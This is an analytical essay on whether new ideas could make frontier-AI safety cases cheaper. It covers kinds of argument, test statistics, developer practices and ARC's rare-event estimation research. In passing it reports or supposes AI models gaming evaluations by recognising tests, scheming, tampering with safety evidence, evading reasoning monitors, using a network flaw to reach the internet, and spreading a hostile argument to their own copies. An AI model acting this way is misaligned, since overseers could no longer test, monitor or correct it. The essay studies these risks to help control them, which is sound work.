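# Could new ideas make AI safety cases far cheaper? Breakthroughs, diminishing returns and the value of large safety programmes

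## What a safety case is and what would count as making it cheaper

A safety case is an organised argument that draws on evidence to show why a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice formally entered Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026) and later spread to aircraft, cars and healthcare. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have tried to apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A safety case for these models is meant to rule out catastrophic harm, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage.

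Such cases are expensive, and perhaps nobody yet knows how to write one for the AI systems that worry people most. A new idea might solve both problems. How likely that is, and how much a large safety programme should spend on the chance, depends on what "the cost of a safety case" means, and people use the phrase in several ways.

### The parts of a case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case for a trillion-parameter language model that anyone with a free online account can use. The developer claims that the model's chance of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year, because the model could not do such harm even if it tried. To support this, experts identify a set of dangerous capabilities, which Buhl and colleagues call red lines, and the developer argues that a model that reaches none of them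 cannot cause such an event.

The evidence consists of a report on how the developer searched for risks, the results of consulting experts about the red lines, the test results and the scripts that produced them, a report from outsiders who attacked the model, and a forecast of how far users could extend its abilities after release. The last part, the assumptions, sets the scope of the case. The developer allows for a year of progress in prompting and in scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps), and for some further training. Once progress uses up that allowance, the case lapses and the developer has to write a new one.

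The developer bears the burden of proof throughout. A reviewer starts by presuming that the system is unsafe. Following a standard or running the best available tests is not enough to rebut this, because the claim to be proved is that the system is safe.

Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that it is a sufficient case. None of the five documents measures a probability of one in ten million, so it has to be inferred from failed tests and expert opinion. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a deployment window, the period for which a case holds. If the window is a year, that limit is ten thousand times looser, though the two groups define the harm slightly differently. A price for "a safety case" therefore means little without a stated level of acceptable risk, especially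 because testing alone can show that a failure is rare only after a great many tests.

### Four kinds of argument

The argument in that sketch is one of four kinds that Clymer and colleagues describe, using the example of an owner arguing that a diamond is safe from a robber. The owner could argue that the robber is an infant who cannot walk, that he is in jail, that he obeys the law, or that the manager of a hired security firm says the diamond is safe.

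The infant corresponds to an inability argument. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, lists the ways in which the model or its users could cause a catastrophe. It then builds harmless proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan. The developer trains the model on human demonstrations of these tasks, to bring out any ability it might be hiding, and shows that it still fails. Two harder steps remain, which are to show that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use and that the red team is about as inventive as the attackers it stands in for.

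A control argument has the same structure but also takes into account the safeguards around the model. The developer grants that the model could do harm without them, and shows that monitoring, isolation and similar measures would stop it. The analysis assumes that the model and some users are trying to cause harm and will follow the best plan they have. The argument also requires the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, to be secure against theft, since a thief could run the model without these measures.

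In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause a catastrophe but argues that it would not. The evidence is consistent good behaviour across a wide range of tests. But deployment differs from testing, and some inputs that trigger terrible behaviour may be too rare to appear in any test. A developer could try to show that the model is not faking good behaviour while it waits for an opportunity, or try to tell from its internal workings whether it represents its own action as harmful. Clymer and colleagues expect both routes to need fundamental research advances.

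Finally, in a deference argument, AI advisers vouch for other AI systems, and the developer shows that the advisers' judgement is at least as reliable as that of human officials. The developer still needs a trustworthiness argument for the advisers themselves.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four arguments in this order as models grow stronger, and the record so far fits. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, once wrote that existing models lacked the abilities needed for an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough for that risk. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack, its most serious capability level. An inability argument is hard to sustain for that risk.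 In November OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies on security and sandboxing (running a model in a sealed environment) during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended. This is effectively a control argument, although OpenAI does not call it one and would presumably have preferred to claim trustworthiness.

Clymer and colleagues score sixteen example arguments on three scales: how soon a developer could use the argument, the most confidence it could give, and how capable a system it could cover. None gets the top score on all three. For example, tests for dangerous capabilities are practical now and can be very convincing, but they stop working at about the point where a model can do half of the economy's cognitive work, because such a model would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

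### One-off and repeated costs

The cost of a safety case can mean two different things. The first is the cost of acquiring the knowledge that makes a kind of case possible at all, such as how to tell a sincere model from one that is feigning, or under what conditions training on demonstrations brings out a hidden ability. The field needs to acquire this knowledge only once, and if the results are public, every developer can use them. The second is the cost of applying that knowledge to a particular system, which developers incur again for each system in tests, computing power, staff time, delay and abilities given up.

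If the knowledge costs *K*, each case costs *c*, and developers write *n* cases, the total cost is *K* + *nc*. Suppose *K* is 1,000 units and *c* is 20. With a hundred cases, the total is 3,000, and halving *c* saves 1,000 while halving *K* saves 500. With ten cases, the total is 1,200, and halving *c* saves 100 while halving *K* still saves 500. Which cost a researcher should try to reduce therefore depends on how many cases will be needed.

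That number may be large. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Such a requirement would cover training runs as well as finished products. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, go further. They object that AI safety cases so far mostly justify a release after the fact, whereas engineers in other industries maintain a case from the first design until the system is retired. Maintaining a case for that long presumably costs more per system.

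OpenAI has also published figures it gathered after its AI agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. It estimates that its new monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors (the compute used to run models rather than train them), though the share varies a good deal between workloads. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, and wrote of "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Later it held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it lacked the time to meet its own standards.

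These figures mix different kinds of cost. The monitoring overhead is a repeated cost in the strict sense, since it recurs with every hour of use. Much of the two-week pause was spent hardening research environments, which a company does once and then maintains. None of the figures is the price of a complete safety case, which OpenAI itself calls an "aspirational north star". They are the company's own account of what partial safeguards cost it, and a full case for the same models would have to cover those safeguards and a good deal more.

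### The safety tax

The safety tax, also called the alignment tax, is the extra cost or lost performance of a safe system compared with the most capable unsafe one. It partly overlaps with the cost of a safety case. Monitoring counts towards both, because it makes the system safer and also supplies evidence. But a developer might build a model that is harmless and just as capable. The safety tax would then be almost zero, but the developer would still have to pay the full cost of proving to a reviewer that the model is harmless. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the tax could even fall below zero, but even then the developer would have to pay for the evidence.

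*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (2026) treats the loss of capability mathematically. Young splits the loss into a part determined by the structure of the data and a remainder that shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/*d* as the model's dimension *d* grows. In this theory, larger models lose less capability, but never less than the first part. The result is theoretical and covers only one component of the tax, leaving out staff, testing and delay.

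*Safety tax functions* describes how the safety tax changes as a technology grows more powerful. Some problems are once-and-done: once someone finds the solution, applying it costs almost nothing, as with building in non-flammable materials. Others, such as computer security, are ongoing, because each advance in the underlying systems creates new vulnerabilities and the defensive work never ends. Most real problems are a mixture. The essay plots the ratio of safety investment to capability investment against capability, and predicts that the typical curve will rise to a peak and then level off. At the peak, society is still paying for research into how to be safe, while on the later plateau it pays only for routine measures. A peak of 0.1% would be easy to manage, but a peak at which safety needed a thousand times the capability budget would require very serious coordination. In these terms,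 research that reduces one-off costs lowers the peak, and research that reduces recurring costs lowers the plateau.

### Breakthroughs and steady improvements

A conceptual breakthrough is a new idea that changes how cost grows as the problem gets harder, which can mean a more capable model or a stricter standard. A steady improvement makes a known method cheaper but leaves that growth unchanged. People tend to call an idea a breakthrough when it surprises them, but defining the term by the idea's effect is more useful for judging a research programme.

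Templates are an example of steady improvement. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the claims, arguments and evidence used in AI safety cases into types and builds a reusable template from them. An author who starts from the template doesn't have to design the argument from scratch. But the template doesn't reduce the number of tests, or the extra work needed to meet a standard ten times stricter.

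Error-correcting codes are the clearest example of a breakthrough in the sense meant here. Suppose a communication line flips one bit in ten. If the sender transmits each bit three times and the receiver takes the majority, about 3% of the bits are still wrong. Getting down to one error in ten million takes 27 copies of each bit, and stricter targets take more. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that a sender who encodes long blocks of the message together can meet any target at a fixed rate, which on this line is fewer than two transmitted bits per message bit. Stricter targets still require longer blocks and harder decoding, but they no longer require more transmitted bits for each bit of message. Whether something similar is possible for AI safety cases is an open question.

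The definition excludes some ideas of great practical value. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes to keep expensive safety measures for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such measures multiply the cost of a task by ten and apply to one task in a hundred, the total bill rises by 9% instead of 900%. That is an enormous saving, and yet the cost of each dangerous task grows with difficulty just as it did before. (The developer would also need good grounds for trusting whatever sorts the dangerous tasks from the rest.)

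Clymer and colleagues make a similar distinction using a different criterion. They give their lowest practicality rating to arguments that need breakthroughs of a kind not yet seen in the relevant fields, and their middle rating to arguments that need advances of a kind already being made incrementally. Rating the research this way is sensible for forecasting when an argument will be ready, but it doesn't show what the argument will cost to use, because a wholly new idea could lead to a safety case that is ruinously expensive to apply.

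"Cheaper" can also mean several things. A new method might let a developer make the same case for less money, for instance by cutting a monitoring overhead from 20% to 2%. It might also let the developer make a stronger case for the same money, for instance by bringing the estimated risk down from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand. These two improvements are closely related, since a developer can usually spend some of a saving on more rigour. A third kind of improvement is to make a case possible where none existed. Buhl and colleagues judge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities. A safety case for those systems has no current cost to reduce. A new method would be valuable because it would let a developer deploy such a system with good grounds for thinking it safe, when previously the developer could only hold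 it back or deploy it without those grounds.

A large safety programme would increase the money, computing power or time spent on safety research several-fold. Suppose that returns to ordinary research are logarithmic, so that each doubling of total resources adds the same amount of progress. An eightfold increase then adds three such steps, but the third takes four times as many extra resources as the first, so a sceptic can fairly object that most of the money achieves little. However, the field may be missing a large idea that would change how quickly costs rise with progress, or make possible a kind of safety case that nobody can make today. How much should that possibility add to the value of the programme, given that the idea may not exist, may come too late, or may be found without the extra money?

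## Why it is expensive to show that a dangerous failure is rare

Much of the cost of a safety case comes from a basic statistical fact that applies to brakes and vaccines as much as to AI. It is cheap to show that a system usually works, but the number of tests needed to show that it almost never fails grows in proportion to how rare the failure has to be.

### The arithmetic of clean tests

Suppose that a system fails in each trial with an unknown probability *p*, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen none can rule out every value of *p* that would have made such a clean record very unlikely. By convention "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%, so the largest value of *p* that the tester cannot rule out satisfies

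(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Feakins and colleagues mention work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, cut a model's rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. About 300 trials without a failure are enough to support a bound of 1%. A bound of one in a million needs three million such trials, or about 4.7 million trials in total if a single failure occurs. A system with a true failure rate of one in ten million, ten times better than the target, still has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in three million trials.

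Extra confidence, by contrast, costs little. Moving from 95% to 99% only changes the 3 in the formula to 4.6.

The cost of three million trials depends on what each trial involves. If a short exchange with a chatbot costs one cent to run and grade, the total is $30,000, which any AI company can afford. If each trial is a day of work by an AI agent and costs $100, the total is $300 million. A grader that catches only half of the failures doubles the number of trials needed.

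The harder problem is that a widely used model has so many chances to fail. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% limit on the chance of catastrophe over a deployment window. If people use the model *N* times in that window and each use carries the same small risk *p*, the total risk is about *Np*. For that to stay below 0.001, *p* must be below 0.001/*N*, and showing this takes 3,000*N* trials without a failure. The developer would therefore have to run 3,000 tests for every time people will use the model in that window. Developers can do better by concentrating their tests on the uses most likely to go wrong, but then they need some reason other than the tests to think that the remaining uses are harmless.

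### One failure per billion flight-hours

Aviation has faced this problem for decades. The usual standard for airliners is that a catastrophic failure of a system should happen no more than about once in a billion flight-hours. By the same arithmetic, testing this directly would take three billion flight-hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years.

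Engineers avoid this by measuring how often each part fails and combining the results. Suppose two control channels each fail about once in 30,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, that happens about once in a billion hours. Testers can check each channel with roughly 100,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred units on test benches can supply in six weeks. Nearly all of the reduction in testing comes from assuming independence.

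This assumption is hard to defend for software. One of the two classic 1993 papers on the difficulty, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that if one version failed, another could still work. But programmers who work separately still tend to make related mistakes, and showing that the versions fail independently would take about as much testing as the original claim did.

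Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider an assessor who starts with no view about the failure rate (formally, all rates are equally plausible) and watches the software run for *t* hours without failing. The assessor should then put the chance of another *m* hours without failure at *t*/(*t* + *m*). After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand is only one half. For a 99.9% chance, the test has to be 999 times as long as the use that follows. This factor is smaller than the 3,000 above because the calculation averages over the possible failure rates instead of requiring 95% confidence in a bound, but testing for that long is just as impractical. An assessor who wants to claim more needs strong beliefs based on other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, experience with similar products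 or a mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini examined these sources and found that none could support figures like one in a billion.

Aviation regulators approve flight software mainly on evidence of how the developers specified, wrote and checked it, and they don't ask for a measured failure rate.

### What AI adds to the bill

All of this assumes that the trials cover the same mix of situations as real use. The 3/*n* bound gives no protection against anything outside the tested mix. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some employees use a model trained for long-running tasks, saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not caught, and paused access. It then built new tests from those failures and restored limited access. That is a sensible way to improve a test suite, but it relies on the first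 failures being mild enough to learn from.

A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Ordinary software can't do this unless its makers deliberately design it to cheat. Suppose that a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well whenever it does. Only the remaining tenth can reveal a dangerous tendency, so three million clean trials count as only 300,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials is enough. The developer doesn't know what share of tests the model recognises either, and has to estimate it by studying a model that may have reason to hide it.

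The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. It also wants to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders used in training, so that training does not teach the model to evade monitors that read this reasoning. The thresholds can halt a training run, and hiding the reasoning removes information that would make grading easier. More realistic tests also help, but a test that looks exactly like real work tends to cost about as much as the work itself.

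Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk, adds the concern that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they might be able to tamper with the evidence. The policy therefore asks for very high standards of evidence at that stage, including a careful look at whether much of the key evidence is suspect. A developer then has to pay for checking that the results are genuine as well as for the tests themselves.

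Evidence also goes out of date. Three million clean trials of one model are only indirect evidence about its successor, and OpenAI says AI safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power partly because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. An aircraft maker can spread the cost of certification over decades of flying, while an AI developer may replace a model within months. Anthropic notes that a developer might write one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. If one analysis covered ten releases, the cost per release would fall to a tenth. But the developer would need to know which differences between models matter for safety, and the field lacks that kind of knowledge.

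Finally, a single failure may be impossible to undo. Aviation has learned a good deal from its disasters, because after a crash investigators find the cause and regulators can ground the fleet. Joshua Clymer, lead author of *Safety Cases*, points out that nobody can train systems capable of taking over, be wrong about them, and try again many times. He also worries about rare failures that spread. In his example, a model very occasionally turns against people and then sends all its other copies the argument that convinced it, until many of them are hostile. A million copies would then not fail independently, and one rare failure could be enough to cause an irreversible disaster.

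### What developers have managed so far

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for frontier training runs are the most detailed account so far of what a developer's safety case might involve. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure. The safety documentation has to cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the sandbox contains the model, and how monitors watch it. Another employee then looks for holes in the argument and independently estimates the risk in a dissent report, to which the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically, and the company must have a plan for pausing every affected run when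 a new finding undermines the case.

These requirements are mostly about process, much like the evidence that regulators accept for flight software. They take staff time and cause delays when something goes wrong. They cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, as The Indian Express notes.

By November OpenAI had put safety cases into practice and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. It acknowledged that its requirements slow releases. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports one delay of 11 days, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a model in training used a network configuration flaw to get limited internet access in September.

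Monitoring a model in use reduces how much testing has to show beforehand, but it takes staff time as well as computing power. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A monitor sensitive enough to catch rare failures will raise many false alarms, and someone has to deal with each one.

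The latest proposal from OpenAI's leaders would extend these demands to the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. For the first limit, the evidence would centre on whether people can monitor the models, because OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. If so, the cost of a control argument will rise with each generation of models even if the required level of safety stays the same.

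Anthropic has become more cautious about what it promises. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its most demanding recommendations are for developers of models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic says these developers should make a strong argument that neither hostile states, nor malicious employees, nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe. It lists substantial work of its own towards this, but says that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

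Anthropic gives competition as its main reason, rather than the impossibility of strong safety cases. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It also has technical doubts, chiefly about models that can detect and manipulate tests. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026, and the first revision made clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI prefers Anthropic's candour to commitments that the company would not have kept, but notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

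An earlier notice from the company shows the technical difficulty better. The previous version of its policy required an affirmative case about the risk of misaligned goals for any model that passed a certain threshold for automating AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed it, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. So it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Inability arguments are supposed to be the easy kind, but this one was already getting harder to make.

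### Will anyone make a high-assurance case in time?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in January 2025 that AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short, by which he means that very powerful AI arrives within about four years. He sees two technical obstacles. The first is securing a model well enough to stop the most capable states from stealing it, which is the fifth and highest level on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. The second is scheming, where a model hides its real aims from the people testing it. Greenblatt doubts that companies will deal with either in time, and thinks a company without a convincing case is unlikely to slow down on its own.

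Events since then fit most of this. Even for the whole industry, Anthropic recommends only security roughly at RAND's fourth level. Greenblatt would rather have companies report the risks they find than argue that their models are safe, and Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months. He was perhaps too pessimistic about companies slowing down. OpenAI has paused training more than once and held back a model, and InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. Anthropic says the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. But these delays lasted weeks, while a high-assurance case might take years of research.

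Clymer is more hopeful, although he distinguishes between risks. He thinks companies could already write comprehensive cases for current models, but that publishing them takes more work than it is worth. He believes OpenAI and Anthropic could give high assurance against the misuse of their models to make biological weapons, partly because skilled contractors spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's safeguards and found them robust. By the 3/*n* rule, if attackers spent 3,000 hours and found nothing, the rate of successful attacks is probably below one per thousand hours of effort. That is good evidence that a lone amateur would fail, but it would still allow up to a hundred successes by a community of attackers who put in 100,000 hours between them. Clymer therefore also relies on the company to watch for attacks on sale and fix them quickly.

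For AI far beyond human ability, he doesn't expect companies to be able to give high assurance for at least five years. But he thinks developers could become more than 90% confident that such a system was safe, or even more than 95% with a couple of years of careful research. They would do this through a chain of deference arguments, in which each AI system, starting with one that people already trust, helps to build and vouch for the next. Every link adds risk, so in a chain of ten, each would have to be about 99.5% reliable for the whole chain to reach 95%.

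Clymer acknowledges that many people would find 95% surprisingly high, but it still leaves a 5% chance of disaster, fifty times the example limit of 0.1%. So a hopeful expert and a pessimistic one can agree that high assurance for such systems will not be available soon. They differ mainly about how much to value weaker assurance.

### The safety engineers' objection

Safety engineers complain instead that AI researchers have misread what safety cases are for. AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their success in other industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this reasoning works only if AI researchers also adopt the methods behind that success. In aerospace, they argue, an engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development. Test flights without crashes are only part of the evidence, and testing what happens when a bird hits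 an engine or propeller is one step among many.

On this view, the proper procedure begins with a list of hazards. Engineers eliminate the hazards they can, reduce the others by changing the design or limiting the damage, and record the remaining risk. A named person in a specified job then decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. When people skip these steps and write the argument at the end, they produce what the field calls "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made. Greenblatt similarly worries that writing a safety case puts researchers in the mindset of arguing for a conclusion. Feakins and colleagues see this as an old debate in their own field and a reason to build the case from the beginning.

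If they are right, the cost of a safety case looks different in two ways. First, the target can change. British safety law largely requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that whoever is responsible must keep reducing it until the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a measure would cut the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, an expected saving of $9 million. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, the developer must adopt the measure if it costs up to $90 million and may refuse it if it costs more. Under a fixed limit of one in 10,000, the developer would have to pay for the measure whatever its price, or not deploy.

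So the principle limits the cost. But to calculate the limit, the developer needs to know the risk before and after, and these are the small probabilities that are hard to measure with tests. The benefit of reducing the risk of a catastrophe that could kill everyone is also so large that the limit would hardly ever matter.

The other change is that the final tests would have to prove less. Littlewood and Strigini's assessor needed 999 hours of testing for each hour of use because the assessor began by knowing nothing. Evidence from the whole of development could justify starting with more confidence, which would reduce the testing needed. The developer would spend more during development and less on final testing. Relying on evidence from the whole of development also counts against writing a separate safety case for each stage. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal for a "pretraining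 safety case", arguing that the stages of development affect one another, and the same objection would apply to a case that covered only reinforcement learning.

I would expect this to help less with AI than with engines, though, and the engineers' own paper suggests why.

They concede that many quantitative methods from their field may work poorly for systems as uncertain as frontier AI, and their worked example of a safety argument leaves the key results blank, such as an "X%" drop in harmful outputs after filtering the training data. An engine designer can explain why a blade of a certain thickness survives a bird strike, but a developer who filters training data or changes the rewards can't yet work out in advance how much less often the finished model will do something terrible, and has to run the model to find out. Early decisions can replace late tests only to the extent that someone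 understands how those decisions shape the model's behaviour. Otherwise the developer has to count trials without a failure, unless other evidence is available, for instance from mechanistic estimation, which works from a model's internal structure, or from debates between AI systems.

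## Which ideas could cut the cost, and by what mechanism

Under the 3/*n* rule, a developer who relies on trials without failures needs ten times as many to show a failure rate ten times lower. Four lines of research might reduce the need for extra trials. Researchers are trying to calculate the failure rate from a model's weights, extrapolate it from the worst results in a modest sample, have AI systems expose each other's mistakes to a weaker judge, and replace tests with mathematical proof.

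### Calculating the failure rate from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, wants to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe without ever having to observe it cause one. ARC calls this mechanistic estimation. If it worked, a developer would save most of the repeated cost of testing. Evaluation awareness would also matter less, because the estimate wouldn't rely on tests that the model could detect.

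Sampling a network is like estimating the area under a curve by throwing darts at the page and counting how many land below the line. If you know the curve's formula, you can usually integrate it and get a better answer with less work. A neural network is also a formula, though an enormous one, and sampling doesn't use what is in it.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reorganised its research around beating random sampling, a goal it set out in *Competing with sampling* (2025). According to a summary of the post, it gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ trials to estimate the chance of all three. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could test each one separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results. Aircraft engineers do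 the same with two control channels, and in both cases the hard part is establishing independence.

The fullest account of the plan is the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, in which the researcher Mike Winer gives his own view rather than the organisation's. He admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. His example is the share of whole numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion) that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 530 have an even number. Sampling would give an estimate of 53%. A mechanistic estimate starts from an argument that the share should be one half and still applies that argument to all the unchecked numbers, so it barely moves from 50%. If the argument is wrong, the estimate can be very bad. ARC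 is betting that whenever this happens, someone can find a better argument and feed it into the estimator.

Under the plan, researchers detect structure in an AI model's weights as it forms during training and turn it into "advice" for an estimator. The estimator uses the weights, the advice and a description of the inputs the model will receive to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. The developer then trains the model to lower that estimate. Winer lists four necessary ingredients: estimators that work for many kinds of network, tools for finding structure and turning it into advice, a way to handle real-world inputs, and a mathematically defined score for good behaviour. A fifth, optional ingredient is a way to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons.

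Nearly all the results so far concern the estimators. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was an early step. It tested methods on small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal characters or jumbled Spanish words. A "failure" meant that the model chose one particular token (a word or part of a word) to come next. The tokens used had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton found the true values by running each model about four billion times on each kind of text, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

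Researchers tried two approaches to estimating how often a model produces a rare output. Importance sampling looks for inputs that push the model towards that output, samples heavily among them, and weights the results to correct for the oversampling. If the method makes an input a thousand times more common than it would naturally be, that input counts for a thousandth as much. Activation extrapolation works with the model's internal state. In its best version, the researcher splits the numbers from which the model computes its final choice into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into about four billion synthetic ones. If the independence assumption held, the number of runs needed to measure a failure rate *p* would grow roughly as 1/√*p* instead of 1/*p*, so a standard a hundred times stricter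 would require only about ten times as many runs.

Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, and Wu and Hilton point out that this can be impossible even when the probability is easy to estimate. For example, a network might compute a cryptographic hash, a function whose outputs look random. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the function as random makes that output's probability easy to work out. A tester would face a similar problem with a model that misbehaves only when it sees a secret password. Wu and Hilton therefore remained interested in methods that need no examples of the failure, even though those methods did worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) develops another estimator based on internal activations, for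 similarly rare events.

ARC moved on to simpler networks, as Hilton explained in the talk *Low probability estimation*. It also adopted the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that if random sampling can estimate some quantity, a mechanistic method can estimate it at least as well for the same amount of work. For a trained network, the method would also need information about how training had shaped the weights. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods ARC has found that compete with sampling on several problems outside neural networks, including some about random logic formulas.

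### What the 2026 result shows

The best evidence for the principle comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The weights are random, as they are before training, and each input is a list of numbers drawn from a bell curve. The task is to estimate the network's average output from its weights.

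Their method follows the whole distribution of inputs through the network, layer by layer. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, which are the mean, the variances and covariances, and higher-order numbers that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. It is easy to calculate how multiplying by a layer's weights changes the cumulants. The next operation, which in these networks replaces every negative number with zero, requires an approximation. Tracking higher orders of cumulant improves the approximation if the network is wide enough, but takes more computation.

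For a network of width *n* and a typical error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε², because each run takes about *n*² operations and reaching that error takes about 1/ε² runs. Wu and colleagues prove that their method can take time proportional to *n*/ε² if the depth is fixed and the required error is small enough. Their method is therefore faster by a factor that grows with the width of the network, but halving the error still quadruples the time with either method.

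The method looks more promising for rare events. At a width of 256 with four hidden layers, it used about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs and estimated probabilities of just under two in a million with a typical error below 30%. By the standard formula, plain sampling would need roughly six million runs to match that error. The method's advantage over sampling also grew as the events became rarer, as we would expect if it really changed how fast the required computation grows. But once probabilities fell to about one in 50 million, it no longer beat all the simpler alternatives.

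In estimating average outputs, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight layers, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When compared by running time, the method often does worse than sampling, which ARC attributes to unoptimised code.

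Depth is a serious limitation, because modern language models have many layers. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd offered $100,000 in prizes for better estimators of random networks, and allowed any method, including sampling. ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling altogether.

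In the public results of the first phase, running the network on sample inputs worked better than analysing its weights. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's survey of the entries, describes a sampling-free estimator that cut the error of ARC's third-order method by 77% on networks 32 layers deep. Its error was still 7.94 times that of a method that runs the network on a carefully spaced set of inputs. *[Phase 1 write-up] Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, by another contestant, calls the analytic approach "the wrong branch". These are participants' accounts, and a separate run on unseen networks decides the prizes. Analysing the weights did help one leading entry, which calculated what the ninth layer should do on average and used this to correct its samples, reducing its error by about 18%.

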